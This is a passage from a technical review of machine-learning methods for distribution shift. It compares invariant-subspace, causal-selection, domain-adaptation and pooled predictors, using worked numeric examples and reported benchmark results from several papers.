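The combined rule always predicts the opposite of X_U and is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the stable feature alone. In the first row, its prediction differs from that of the predictor used to generate the pseudo-labels. Without the correction, the analyst would use 0.4 instead of 0.1 in that row, which would give a combined probability of 0.67, and the rule would always make the same prediction as the stable feature. In the experiment, the method reached 89.2 per cent accuracy, compared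 with 74.9 per cent for invariant risk minimisation and 9.9 per cent for ordinary training.

The correction divides by 0.25 in this example, so it quadruples any sampling error in the fitted probability. A weaker stable feature makes the denominator smaller, so the correction needs more unlabelled data.

#### What the unlabelled data can and cannot show

The information comes from the association between the two features. If the values are coded as 1 and −1, the average of X_S·Y is 0.5 and the average of X_U·Y in the test environment is −0.8. Because the features are independent given the label, the average of X_S·X_U is the product of these two averages, −0.4. An analyst who knows the 0.5 and observes the −0.4 can divide to recover the −0.8. In the running example, however, the stable and drifting mixtures are uncorrelated whatever the drifting weight is, so their correlation gives no information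 about that weight.

If the independence condition fails, unlabelled data may not determine the label. Eastwood and colleagues give an example with two independent coin flips, X_S and X_U, each 0 or 1. The label could be X_S·X_U or X_S·(1 − X_U). Under both rules, the inputs have the same distribution and the label is 1 half the time when X_S = 1. But the two rules give opposite labels whenever X_S = 1.

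The method can also miss a change in the supposedly stable relation. Suppose X_S agrees with the label only 25 per cent of the time in the new environment, while X_U still agrees 10 per cent of the time. The unlabelled data would look the same if the agreement rates were 75 and 90 per cent, because swapping the two class labels leaves the inputs unchanged. The method would therefore follow X_U and be wrong 90 per cent of the time.

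When the features must be learned from images, the training objective also penalises instability and dependence between the two groups of features given the label. The stable predictor's probabilities must also be correct, so a separate step calibrates them after training. On images of digits whose colours were misleading at test time, the method reached 88.1 per cent accuracy, compared with about 70 per cent without adaptation and 89.9 per cent for a network trained on labelled test data. On the more realistic PACS dataset, average accuracy rose from 78.8 to 81.2 per cent. On Camelyon17, a medical image benchmark, Eastwood and colleagues found that all methods performed similarly after proper tuning.

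The method did well, with 88.6 per cent accuracy, on another synthetic data set that violates the independence condition. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition may be enough, but they do not know what that condition is.

### Why a nonlinear split needs further assumptions

The methods so far either take the network's features as given or train them with penalties. A more ambitious approach tries to recover the latent variables z, the unobserved factors that generated the data x through an unknown nonlinear function x = g(z). *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) notes that exact recovery from the observed data is generally impossible without further assumptions, even in relatively simple cases.

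For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables. Suppose we rotate each point (z₁, z₂) about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. The new coordinates are also independent standard normal variables, but each is a nonlinear mixture of z₁ and z₂. If some function g generates the data from z₁ and z₂, another function generates the same data from the new coordinates. We therefore cannot tell which pair is the original, even from a perfect fit to unlimited data.

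Differences between environments can resolve this. If the mean of z₁ changes and the distribution of z₂ stays the same, the distributions of both twisted coordinates change, so the twisted pair cannot be a split into one changing and one stable factor.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a theorem in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. They assume that g is smooth and invertible, and that the latent variables have a smooth, positive density and are independent of one another within each environment. They also require n_s + 1 environments that differ enough, where n_s is the number of changing variables. To test this, they collect the slopes of the changing variables' log densities at a given point into one vector per environment, then subtract a reference environment's vector from each of the others. The n_s differences must be linearly independent.

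If the changing variables are normal with variance 1, these differences are the differences between their means. The condition is then that the means move in n_s different directions, which ISR-Mean also requires for linear mixtures. An earlier theorem for recovering every variable separately requires 2n + 1 environments for n latent variables. With five changing and five stable variables, that is 21 environments instead of 6.

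The resulting guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues prove that each true changing variable is a function of the estimated changing variables alone. The individual changing variables can remain mixed with one another, which doesn't matter for prediction. But the estimated stable variables may still contain some changing information. Li and colleagues rule this out for stable variables that are irrelevant to the label by assuming further differences between environments. For stable variables that do help predict the label, they show only that the estimated stable and changing variables together determine them. Their classifier therefore uses both groups and the identity of the environment, rather than stable variables alone.

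In a simulation with two stable and two changing variables, three environments should be enough to separate them. Average accuracy in the target environment was 60 per cent with two environments, between 87 and 92 per cent with three or four, and above 99 per cent with five or more. With three or four, the standard deviation across runs exceeded 20 points, so some runs must have failed badly.

On image benchmarks, the method of Li and colleagues averaged 77.8 per cent on Office-Home, compared with 76.2 per cent for the best earlier method in their comparison, and 53.0 per cent on DomainNet, compared with 51.3. These figures are not comparable with those for DARE, because the method trains on unlabelled images from the test environment. They also don't establish whether the network found the true latent variables, which are unknown for real photographs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the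 independence assumption may not hold in practice.

Newer work on time series still relies on such conditions. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) points out that classical dynamic factor models recover the factors only up to an arbitrary invertible linear mixture, which could combine stable and drifting factors. It narrows the ambiguity by assuming that the random shocks driving the factors are non-normal and depend on observed context. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) recovers a hidden variable that describes the environment, up to reordering, rescaling and shifting its components, but only if the observed environments vary enough. The analyst need not know the exact number of components in advance, because any surplus ones should contain only noise.

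### Static and dynamic factors that evolve over time

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*, treat successive periods as environments and try to forecast the drift. Their method, SYNC, assumes that the label depends on static causal factors, dynamic causal factors that change over time, and drift factors that change how the causal factors determine the label. Other static and dynamic factors affect the input but do not cause the label. The static causal factors play a similar role to the invariant subspace. Recurrent networks learn how the dynamic and drift factors change between periods, so SYNC can make predictions for later periods without new labels if the pattern continues.

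Caltran, a benchmark of traffic-camera images, shows why the causal factors need separating from the rest. Most of its images with vehicles were taken during the day, so a network can learn to recognise daylight instead of cars. SYNC compresses each image into static and dynamic features and penalises any information the two groups share. It favours static features that are similar for images of the same class in neighbouring periods, and dynamic features that are closely related to the chosen static ones within a class.

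He and colleagues justify this selection by assuming that, within a class, dynamic causal factors leave less uncertainty about the static causal factors than dynamic spurious factors do. By the definition of mutual information, this is equivalent to their conclusion that the dynamic causal factors share more information with the static ones. They argue that the condition is usually easy to satisfy, but an analyst cannot check it without already knowing the factors. If cars appeared only by day in every period, daylight would be just as consistent within the class as the causal factors and could pass the same test.

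SYNC had the highest average accuracy over seven data sets, 73.1 per cent, compared with 71.9 for the best earlier method and 63.9 for ordinary training. But about three quarters of the gain over ordinary training came from the two synthetic data sets. Results on four real data sets were mixed.

| Data set | Ordinary training | SYNC |
|---|---|---|
| School portraits over 108 years | 87.8 | 90.8 |
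| Traffic cameras (Caltran) | 66.3 | 72.2 |
| Electricity supply | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Online news | 65.9 | 65.6 |

A test on rotated digits compared the contributions of the two kinds of causal factor. Adding only the selection of static factors raised accuracy in the worst test period from 41.9 to 44.1 per cent, while adding only the selection of dynamic factors raised it to 42.9. Average accuracy was higher with the dynamic selection (49.2 per cent) than with the static one (48.7). These differences are small, but they fit the trade-off between worst-case and typical performance in the linear methods. Using both selections gave 45.8 per cent in the worst period and 50.8 on average.

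### Removing shift from pretrained features

Many analysts now start from a large pretrained network instead of training their own. DINOv2, for example, learned general-purpose image features from a large collection of unlabelled images. If weather or lighting occupied a small and separate part of such features, an analyst could remove that part.

The unstable part of the features appears to be small. In *The Domain Is a Residue*, Deixelberger and Steinberger (2026) trained a small network to change the DINOv2 features of foggy, rainy or night-time images so that a separate, frozen network would turn those features into clear daytime images. The change was 13 to 14 per cent of the size of the feature vector in each of these conditions, and 3 to 6 per cent for images that were already clear.

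Separating this part from the content was harder. A classifier labelled all the adapted rain images as clear, compared with 36 to 54 per cent for most of the competing methods. But when Deixelberger and Steinberger used the adaptation to make computer-generated street scenes look like photographs, it also rebuilt facades and trees and replaced the text on signs, though it kept the cars in place.

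The fog data also illustrate the identification problem. The foggy and clear images came from different seasons, so the foggy ones showed bare trees and the clear ones showed summer foliage. Because comparing the two sets cannot separate the effect of weather from that of season, a network that learns to make foggy images resemble clear ones also adds leaves to the trees.

#### When low-rank variation contains the signal

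*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) tests a simpler way to remove shift from DINOv2 features. The task is to detect defects in manufactured objects with only normal images for training. The detector divides an image into 256 patches and compares the features of each patch with those of the most similar normal patch in its memory. A large difference suggests a defect, but a change in lighting or viewpoint can also cause one.

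Muhamath collects the differences in a matrix R, with one row per patch, and approximates it by L + S. The two parts minimise

½‖R − L − S‖² + λ_L·(sum of the singular values of L) + λ_S·(sum of the lengths of the rows of S)

The second term makes L low-rank, so its rows are combinations of a few directions. The third term makes most rows of S zero. The idea is that lighting or noise affects many patches in a similar way and ends up in L, while a defect affects a few patches and stays in S. The detector scores each image using only S.

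The table compares this score with the original one. The measure is the probability that a defective image scores higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test images | All of R | S only |
|---|---|---|
| Engine blades under changed conditions | 0.678 | 0.729 |
| Same blades, "breakdown" defects only | 0.889 | 0.780 |
| Four other object types, clean images | 0.989 | 0.913 |
| Same four types, added noise | 0.988 | 0.893 |
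| Bottles, added noise | 0.742 | 0.987 |

Removing L improved results on the engine blades overall and greatly improved them on noisy bottles, although Muhamath had used the bottles to choose the settings. It worsened results on the other objects and on one of the four types of blade defect. It also made the detector much worse at locating defects on bottles.

A large defect can change many patches in the same direction, just as a change in lighting can, so low rank alone does not show what caused the variation. In the bottle images, 43 components on average accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in R for real defects, compared with 48 for normal images with added noise. The defects were therefore slightly closer to low-rank than the shift that Muhamath wanted to remove. On clean bottle images, L alone separated defective from normal images perfectly. Like stationary subspace analysis,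 the split uses no information about the target, so it can discard the variation that the detector needs.

Weighting S at three quarters and L at one quarter recovered most of the loss on the four other object types, reaching 0.974 on clean images. On the engine blades, the weighted score reached 0.708, between the two original scores. Muhamath suggests choosing the weights with normal images from the new conditions, because these would show how much of the variation there is harmless.

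## Judging whether the split will hold at unseen times

An analyst finds the split in past data but uses it at later times. That step rests on the generalisation assumption, which Lazzaretto and colleagues state in two parts. At every time, including times that nobody has observed yet:

1. The coordinates of the inputs in S_inv are uncorrelated with those in S_res.
2. The best coefficients for predicting the target from S_inv alone stay the same.

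Past data cannot establish this assumption. In the running example, suppose the weight on the stable mixture Z₂ stays at 2 in one possible future and jumps to −2 just after the record ends in another. The historical data are the same in both cases, so no test on them can distinguish the two futures. If Z₂ has variance 0.5, the prediction 2·Z₂ explains 2 units of variance in the first future and −6 in the second. Lazzaretto notes in her thesis that observational data generally can't verify assumptions of this kind, because the assumptions concern a distribution the analyst has no samples from.

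Past data can refute the assumption. If an analyst estimates the split from the first 600 of 1,000 observations and finds that the two parts are clearly correlated in the last 400, the assumption was false for that split. The analyst can move the affected directions to S_res, but whether the new split holds still depends on what happens after observation 1,000.

### Three ways the split can fail

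The following cases use the running example with both variances at 0.5 and a noise variance of 1.

In the first case, Z₁ and Z₂ become correlated at 0.6 after the record ends, while the weight on Z₂ stays at 2. Because of omitted-variable bias, the best weight for predicting from Z₂ alone becomes 2 + 0.6·w_t, so both parts of the assumption fail. At the end of the record, when w_t is 1, the prediction 2·Z₂ would explain 3.2 units of variance instead of 2. By the end of the test period, when w_t is −1.48, it would explain only 0.2. Accuracy would rise at first, so an analyst who monitors only accuracy would notice the failure late.

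This failure can be detected from the new inputs without labels. When the true correlation is zero, the typical error in a sample correlation is 0.25 with 16 observations and 0.1 with 100, so a small sample is enough to detect a correlation of 0.6. Recent labels also limit the resulting error, because subtracting 2·Z₂ from the target leaves w_t·Z₁ plus noise, and regressing this remainder on Z₁ recovers w_t despite the correlation.

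In the second case, the mixtures stay uncorrelated, but the weight on Z₂ starts to fall after the record ends. If it falls to b, the prediction 2·Z₂ explains 2b − 2 units of variance, so it is useless at b = 1 and harmful below that. The inputs look the same as before, so the analyst needs labels to detect the change. In a regression on both mixtures, the estimated weight on Z₂ has a standard error of about 0.4 with 16 labelled observations and 0.14 with 100. A fall from 2 to 1 would probably show up in the smaller sample, but a fall to 1.7 would not.

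Refitting the weight on Z₁ does not correct this error, because Z₁ contains no information about Z₂. When b is 1, the fixed weight adds 0.5 to the mean squared error. Re-estimating both weights with a rolling-window regression on 16 observations adds only about 0.08 more error than estimating one. Fixing the weight on Z₂ is therefore less accurate than re-estimating it once the true weight has moved by more than about 0.4.

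In the third case, the weight on Z₂ was never constant, but the test could not detect the drift. Suppose the record has 500 observations and the weight falls steadily from 2.2 to 1.8. With windows of 62 observations, the average absolute correlation between Z₂'s prediction and its error is about 0.10 from noise alone, and the drift raises it to about 0.11. The procedure would therefore accept Z₂ as invariant with a weight of 2. If the trend continues, predicting with 2·Z₂ will be no more accurate than leaving Z₂ out by 1,000 observations after the record ends.

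A test for a linear trend over the whole record is more sensitive, but with 500 observations the estimated change in the weight would still have a standard error of about 0.22. At the usual 5 per cent level, the test would miss a change of 0.4 more than half the time and would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.6. With 2,000 observations, it would detect a change of 0.4 about 95 per cent of the time. A confidence interval is more useful here than a verdict of "stable". With 500 observations, it would extend about 0.43 on either side of the estimate, so the analyst could see that sizeable drift is still possible.

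| Failure | New inputs alone | New labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| New correlation between the parts | The correlation moves away from zero | The best weight on Z₂ alone changes, but its weight in a regression on both mixtures stays at 2 |
| Coefficient moves after the record ends | No change | The weight on Z₂ agrees with the past at first, then departs from it |
| Drift too small for the test to detect | No change | The weight on Z₂ is already off at the start (1.8 instead of 2) and keeps moving |

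### Checking the split on later blocks

The cross-validation for λ estimates the split partly from data later than the stretch it predicts. A forecaster never has later data, so a check on the generalisation assumption should keep to time order:

1. Estimate the split and β_inv from an initial part of the record, such as the first half. Choose λ and any other settings from this part too.
2. Skip a gap as long as the delay between the last historical data and the predictions in actual use.
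3. On the next block, keep S_inv and β_inv fixed. Compute the correlations between the two parts, then regress the target on all the rotated inputs and compare the weights within S_inv with those of β_inv.
4. On the same block, compare the explained variance of β_inv with that of the pooled regression. If recent labels will be available in use, also keep β_inv fixed, refit only the residual part on the latest observations, and compare the result with a rolling-window regression.
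5. Move the starting part forward and repeat, but keep the last block for one final test after making every choice.

Step 3 tests whether the split still holds, and step 4 tests whether using it improves prediction, so their results can differ. In the running example, a pooled fit to the first half of the record gives Z₁ a weight of 2.5. In the second half, this fit explains about 2.6 units of variance on average, compared with 2 for β_inv, because the drift within the record is too small to make pooling harmful. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would choose the pooled fit, but a pooled fit to the whole record does worse on average than a constant in the later test period.

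The check also has limited power. For the undetected trend, the estimated weight on Z₂ would fall by about 0.2 between the first and second halves of the record, with a standard error of 0.13, and most analysts would accept that as agreement between the halves.

The number of blocks matters as well as their length. If the split passes on all of five later blocks, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent per block at the 95 per cent confidence level, even if the blocks are independent draws from one process and the check never misses a failure. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 blocks without a failure. Neighbouring blocks usually resemble one another, so real records contain less evidence than the same number of independent blocks would. The limit also applies to future blocks only if they come from the same process as past ones, which is close to what the analyst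 wanted to check.

### Grounds for trust beyond the data

Knowledge of how the system works can support assumptions that the data cannot establish, but constant coefficients and zero correlation require different knowledge. In the light tunnel, the LEDs' position beyond the filters supports constant coefficients. It does not support zero correlation, because the correlation between an LED and the main source depends on how someone sets their brightness. An experimenter could secure zero correlation by setting the lights independently at random. A forecaster who only observes the inputs cannot do this, and needs a reason to believe that whatever kept the two parts of the input uncorrelated will continue.

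Varied shifts in the past are another reason to trust the split. Lazzaretto argues that when an analyst can see how several training distributions differ, it may be reasonable to expect future shifts to follow similar patterns. She compares several ways to define which future distributions are possible. One allows any distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution, which generally covers only moderate changes. Another allows any mixture of the observed training distributions, so more varied data protect against a wider range of shifts. Protecting against a wider range usually requires a more conservative predictor, which may be less accurate.

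A record in which the drifting coefficients changed fifty times but the input covariances stayed constant provides little evidence that the stable and drifting parts of the input will remain uncorrelated under new conditions. The evidence is better if the covariances also changed many times and the two parts remained uncorrelated each time.

Causal arguments also apply to input shifts larger than any past ones, but only if the inputs include all the direct causes of the target. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, point out that analysts can rarely claim to have measured all the causes, and that an unmeasured cause that varies between environments can change the observed relation. The causal mechanism may also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, cite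 studies suggesting that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

### Invariance across past environments and a new one

Even when the mechanism behind the target never changes, stability across past environments may not extend to the next one. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example with four inputs. X₁ and X₂ cause the target, and X₃ and X₄ are effects of it:

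Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y, X₃ = Y + U₃, X₄ = Y + U₄

X₁, X₂ and the three noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The new environment adds a constant t directly to X₁, X₂ and X₃, but not to X₄. The table shows the mean squared error in the new environment for linear predictors trained on plentiful data from the old one. The first row follows from the equations, and Kostin and colleagues give the other rows.

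| Inputs used | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 + t² |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

If two past environments differ only in the mean of X₁, all eight subsets that contain X₁ have the same relation to Y in both. Invariant causal prediction therefore returns only X₁. X₁ is a true cause of Y, but using it alone leaves X₂ in the error, which grows without limit as X₂ shifts. The best invariant subset, {X₁, X₂, X₄}, is also among the eight, but the past data give no reason to choose it over the others. Explained variance would not reveal this failure because constant offsets do not affect it, so an analyst should also monitor the average error.

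Using all four inputs is best when t is below about 1.22. For larger shifts, {X₁, X₂, X₄} is better. The analyst therefore needs to know how large the shift is as well as which relations are invariant, and a few labels from the new environment can help.

#### How many new labels are enough

Kostin and colleagues use old data to train one linear predictor for each candidate subset. They split the m new labelled observations into two halves and fit an ordinary regression to the first half. They discard every predictor whose predictions are too far from the regression's, and return the regression if no predictor is left. On the second half, they combine the remaining predictors into a weighted average, discard those too far from the average, and repeat until a round discards none. If a round would discard every remaining predictor, they return the one closest to the average.

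Their main theorem bounds the excess error, which is the error above that of the best linear predictor in the new environment. With p inputs, n old observations and probability at least 1 − α, it is at most the smaller of

C·(p + log(1/α))/m and ε* + Δ_max + 3r

The first expression is the usual bound for a regression on the new labels alone, where C is a constant. In the second, ε* is the excess error of the best candidate, and r is the extra error from having finite old data, which is of order √(p/n). Δ_max is the largest gap in error between the best candidate and any other that the new labels are too few to rule out. The bound therefore implies that the error is not much larger than with the new data alone, and it can be much smaller when one candidate is good and the rest are clearly worse.

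The theorem assumes that observations are independent within each environment and that inputs, targets and coefficients are bounded. No direction in input space may have a variance close to zero in either environment. The number of new labels must be at least of order p·log(p/α), and the two cut-offs for discarding candidates must be large enough. A regression on new data alone needs a number of labels proportional to p/ε to reach an excess error of ε. In favourable cases, the procedure can reach the same accuracy with a number of labels that doesn't depend on ε.

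The number of labels, m, needed to tell two candidates apart depends on Δ, the difference between their errors in the new environment. An m of order 1/Δ is enough, provided it also meets the theorem's minimum. Kostin and colleagues prove that if m is below a constant divided by Δ, any rule that picks one of the two candidates will, for some distributions, have a fixed chance of picking the worse one. Algorithms that need not pick either candidate still have a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8.

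In the four-input example, the gap between the best invariant subset and the full set is |t²/9 − 1/6|, which is about 0.007 when t is 1.25 and 0.83 when t is 3. Ignoring the theorem's minimum number of labels, telling the two sets apart therefore takes 1/120 as many labels at t = 3 as at t = 1.25. A small gap is hard to detect, but choosing the wrong set does little harm when the gap is small.

In simulations of this example, the procedure used the full set after small shifts and the best invariant subset after large ones, with either 4 or 8 new labels. After medium shifts, 4 labels were too few to remove the unstable candidates, and the error rose above that of the invariant predictor, generally by more when the list of candidates was longer. Kostin and colleagues prove that in linear causal models where a shift of size t changes the inputs but not the target's own mechanism, the error of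 non-invariant candidates generally grows in proportion to t². The gaps in error among the invariant candidates don't grow, so a large shift doesn't make it easier to find the best of them.

The theorem applies to any candidate subsets of the inputs, causal or not, and S_inv is such a subset after the rotation. The theorem could therefore also help a forecaster choose between β_inv and the pooled fit. In the running example with both variances at 0.5, the two predictors differ by |2w − 2| units of explained variance, where w is the current weight on Z₁. The gap is 5 when w is −1.5 and 0.4 when w is 0.8, so the milder shift requires about twelve times as many labels. This calculation assumes that the rotation is known, and estimating it adds error that the theorem does not cover.

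Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on the light tunnel of Gamella and colleagues, with a light-sensor reading as the target and the filter angles hidden. They trained on three environments of 10,000 observations each and tested on a fourth in which an intervention had strongly shifted the data. The pooled model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and the intersection from invariant causal prediction. Their procedure had low error even with few new labels. For this test, they estimated the cut-offs from the data, which worked best in practice but may not satisfy the theorem's condition.

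Kostin and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the nine, probably because many unmeasured variables affect these genes. The researchers had to start from all 512 subsets, so causal knowledge did not narrow the list of candidates.

### Stable and pooled predictors on real data

The largest comparison is unfavourable to causal predictors. Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has naturally differing domains, such as racial groups for diabetes. Using published research and medical advice, they labelled an input "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and reverse causation is hard to argue. A broader group, "arguably causal", also includes inputs with plausible or two-way effects.

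They trained standard models, such as boosted trees and neural networks, on each group of inputs and on all of them. They tuned the models only on data from the training domains, then measured accuracy there and in the new domain. The main results came from about 42,000 models.

Using all the inputs gave the best accuracy in both the training and the new domains in all 16 tasks, up to sampling error. The arguably causal inputs likewise did at least as well as the causal ones. In seven tasks, models with only causal inputs did little more than predict the most common class. Causal inputs did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the training domain to the new one with all inputs than with causal inputs. Causal inputs had the smaller drop only in hospital mortality, where the model just predicted the most common class.

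Invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods could be tested on the eight tasks with enough training domains, and none improved on a standard model that used the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it found causes in only one. They also identified likely effects of the target in five tasks. Used alone, these effects predicted very poorly in the new domain in two of the five tasks, but adding them to the arguably causal inputs improved accuracy in all five.

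Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs per task. Only a few did significantly better than the full set, all in a task about whether students answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tests, which is clearly a cause of the answer. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result.

The causal group's disadvantage probably comes partly from having so little information, with only 4 of 25 inputs for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the arguably causal groups were much larger and still did not beat the full set. Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason. If domains differ only in how common each combination of input values is, the best classifier for one domain is best for all, and a model close to it does not require causal selection. They doubt that data of this kind meet the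 assumptions of the theory behind causal selection, though they do not dispute the theory itself.

#### Objections to the comparison

Machlanski and colleagues question the causal labels. In three of the tasks where causal predictors had the largest disadvantage, they found that many inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between domains. Many non-causal inputs had a nearly constant relation to the target. The causal groups were therefore not stable, either because the labels were wrong or because unmeasured variables affected both the inputs and the target. Machlanski and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with inputs chosen for measured stability, so they did not show that such inputs would have predicted better.

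They did simulate a case in which the causal input wins. The target is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r contains the non-causal inputs, and s is 1 in training. When s stays at 1 in the test data, using all the inputs is better. When it changes to −1, using x alone is better. For instance, if r is a single input with variance 1 that is unrelated to x, b is 1 and the noise has variance 1, then using x alone gives an error of 2 in both cases. Using both inputs gives 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. The two are equally good when s is 0.5. But r enters the equation for y in the same way as x, except that its coefficient changes. The simulation therefore supports a preference for stable coefficients, which is the aim of the invariant subspace, more than a preference for causes.

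Other researchers blame the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ordinary training often wins because many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in the unstable relations. On such benchmarks, models more accurate in training domains also tend to be more accurate in new ones, which should not happen if the extra accuracy came from relations that later break down. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a test is useful only if non-causal relations reverse or become much noisier in the new domain.

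Average accuracy can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that mixing different kinds of test cases can produce a strong positive correlation between accuracy in old and new domains, even when unstable relations harm predictions for some kinds of cases. They use a gradient-based search to find the affected groups. For example, if using all the inputs raises accuracy by 3 percentage points on 90 per cent of cases and lowers it by 20 points on the rest, average accuracy still rises by 0.7 points.

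These objections explain why a stable predictor could be valuable despite its poor record on benchmarks, but they are not evidence that harmful shifts are common. Stable predictors will win on a test set built around reversed relations, much as they did in the simulated tests of β_inv. Their value in a particular application depends on how often relations reverse there, which a benchmark selected for reversals cannot measure.

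A few labels from the new environment may change how causal methods compare with pooled models. Kostin and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one on intensive care, in which such labels made causal methods substantially better than pooled models. They say the results are weaker without these labels because the past environments often do not identify the invariant inputs, and because those inputs may predict poorly in the new environment even when they are known.

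There is less evidence from time-ordered data. The light-tunnel results come from one laboratory device, and SYNC's mixed results on real data don't isolate the value of the stable part because the method also forecasts the drift.
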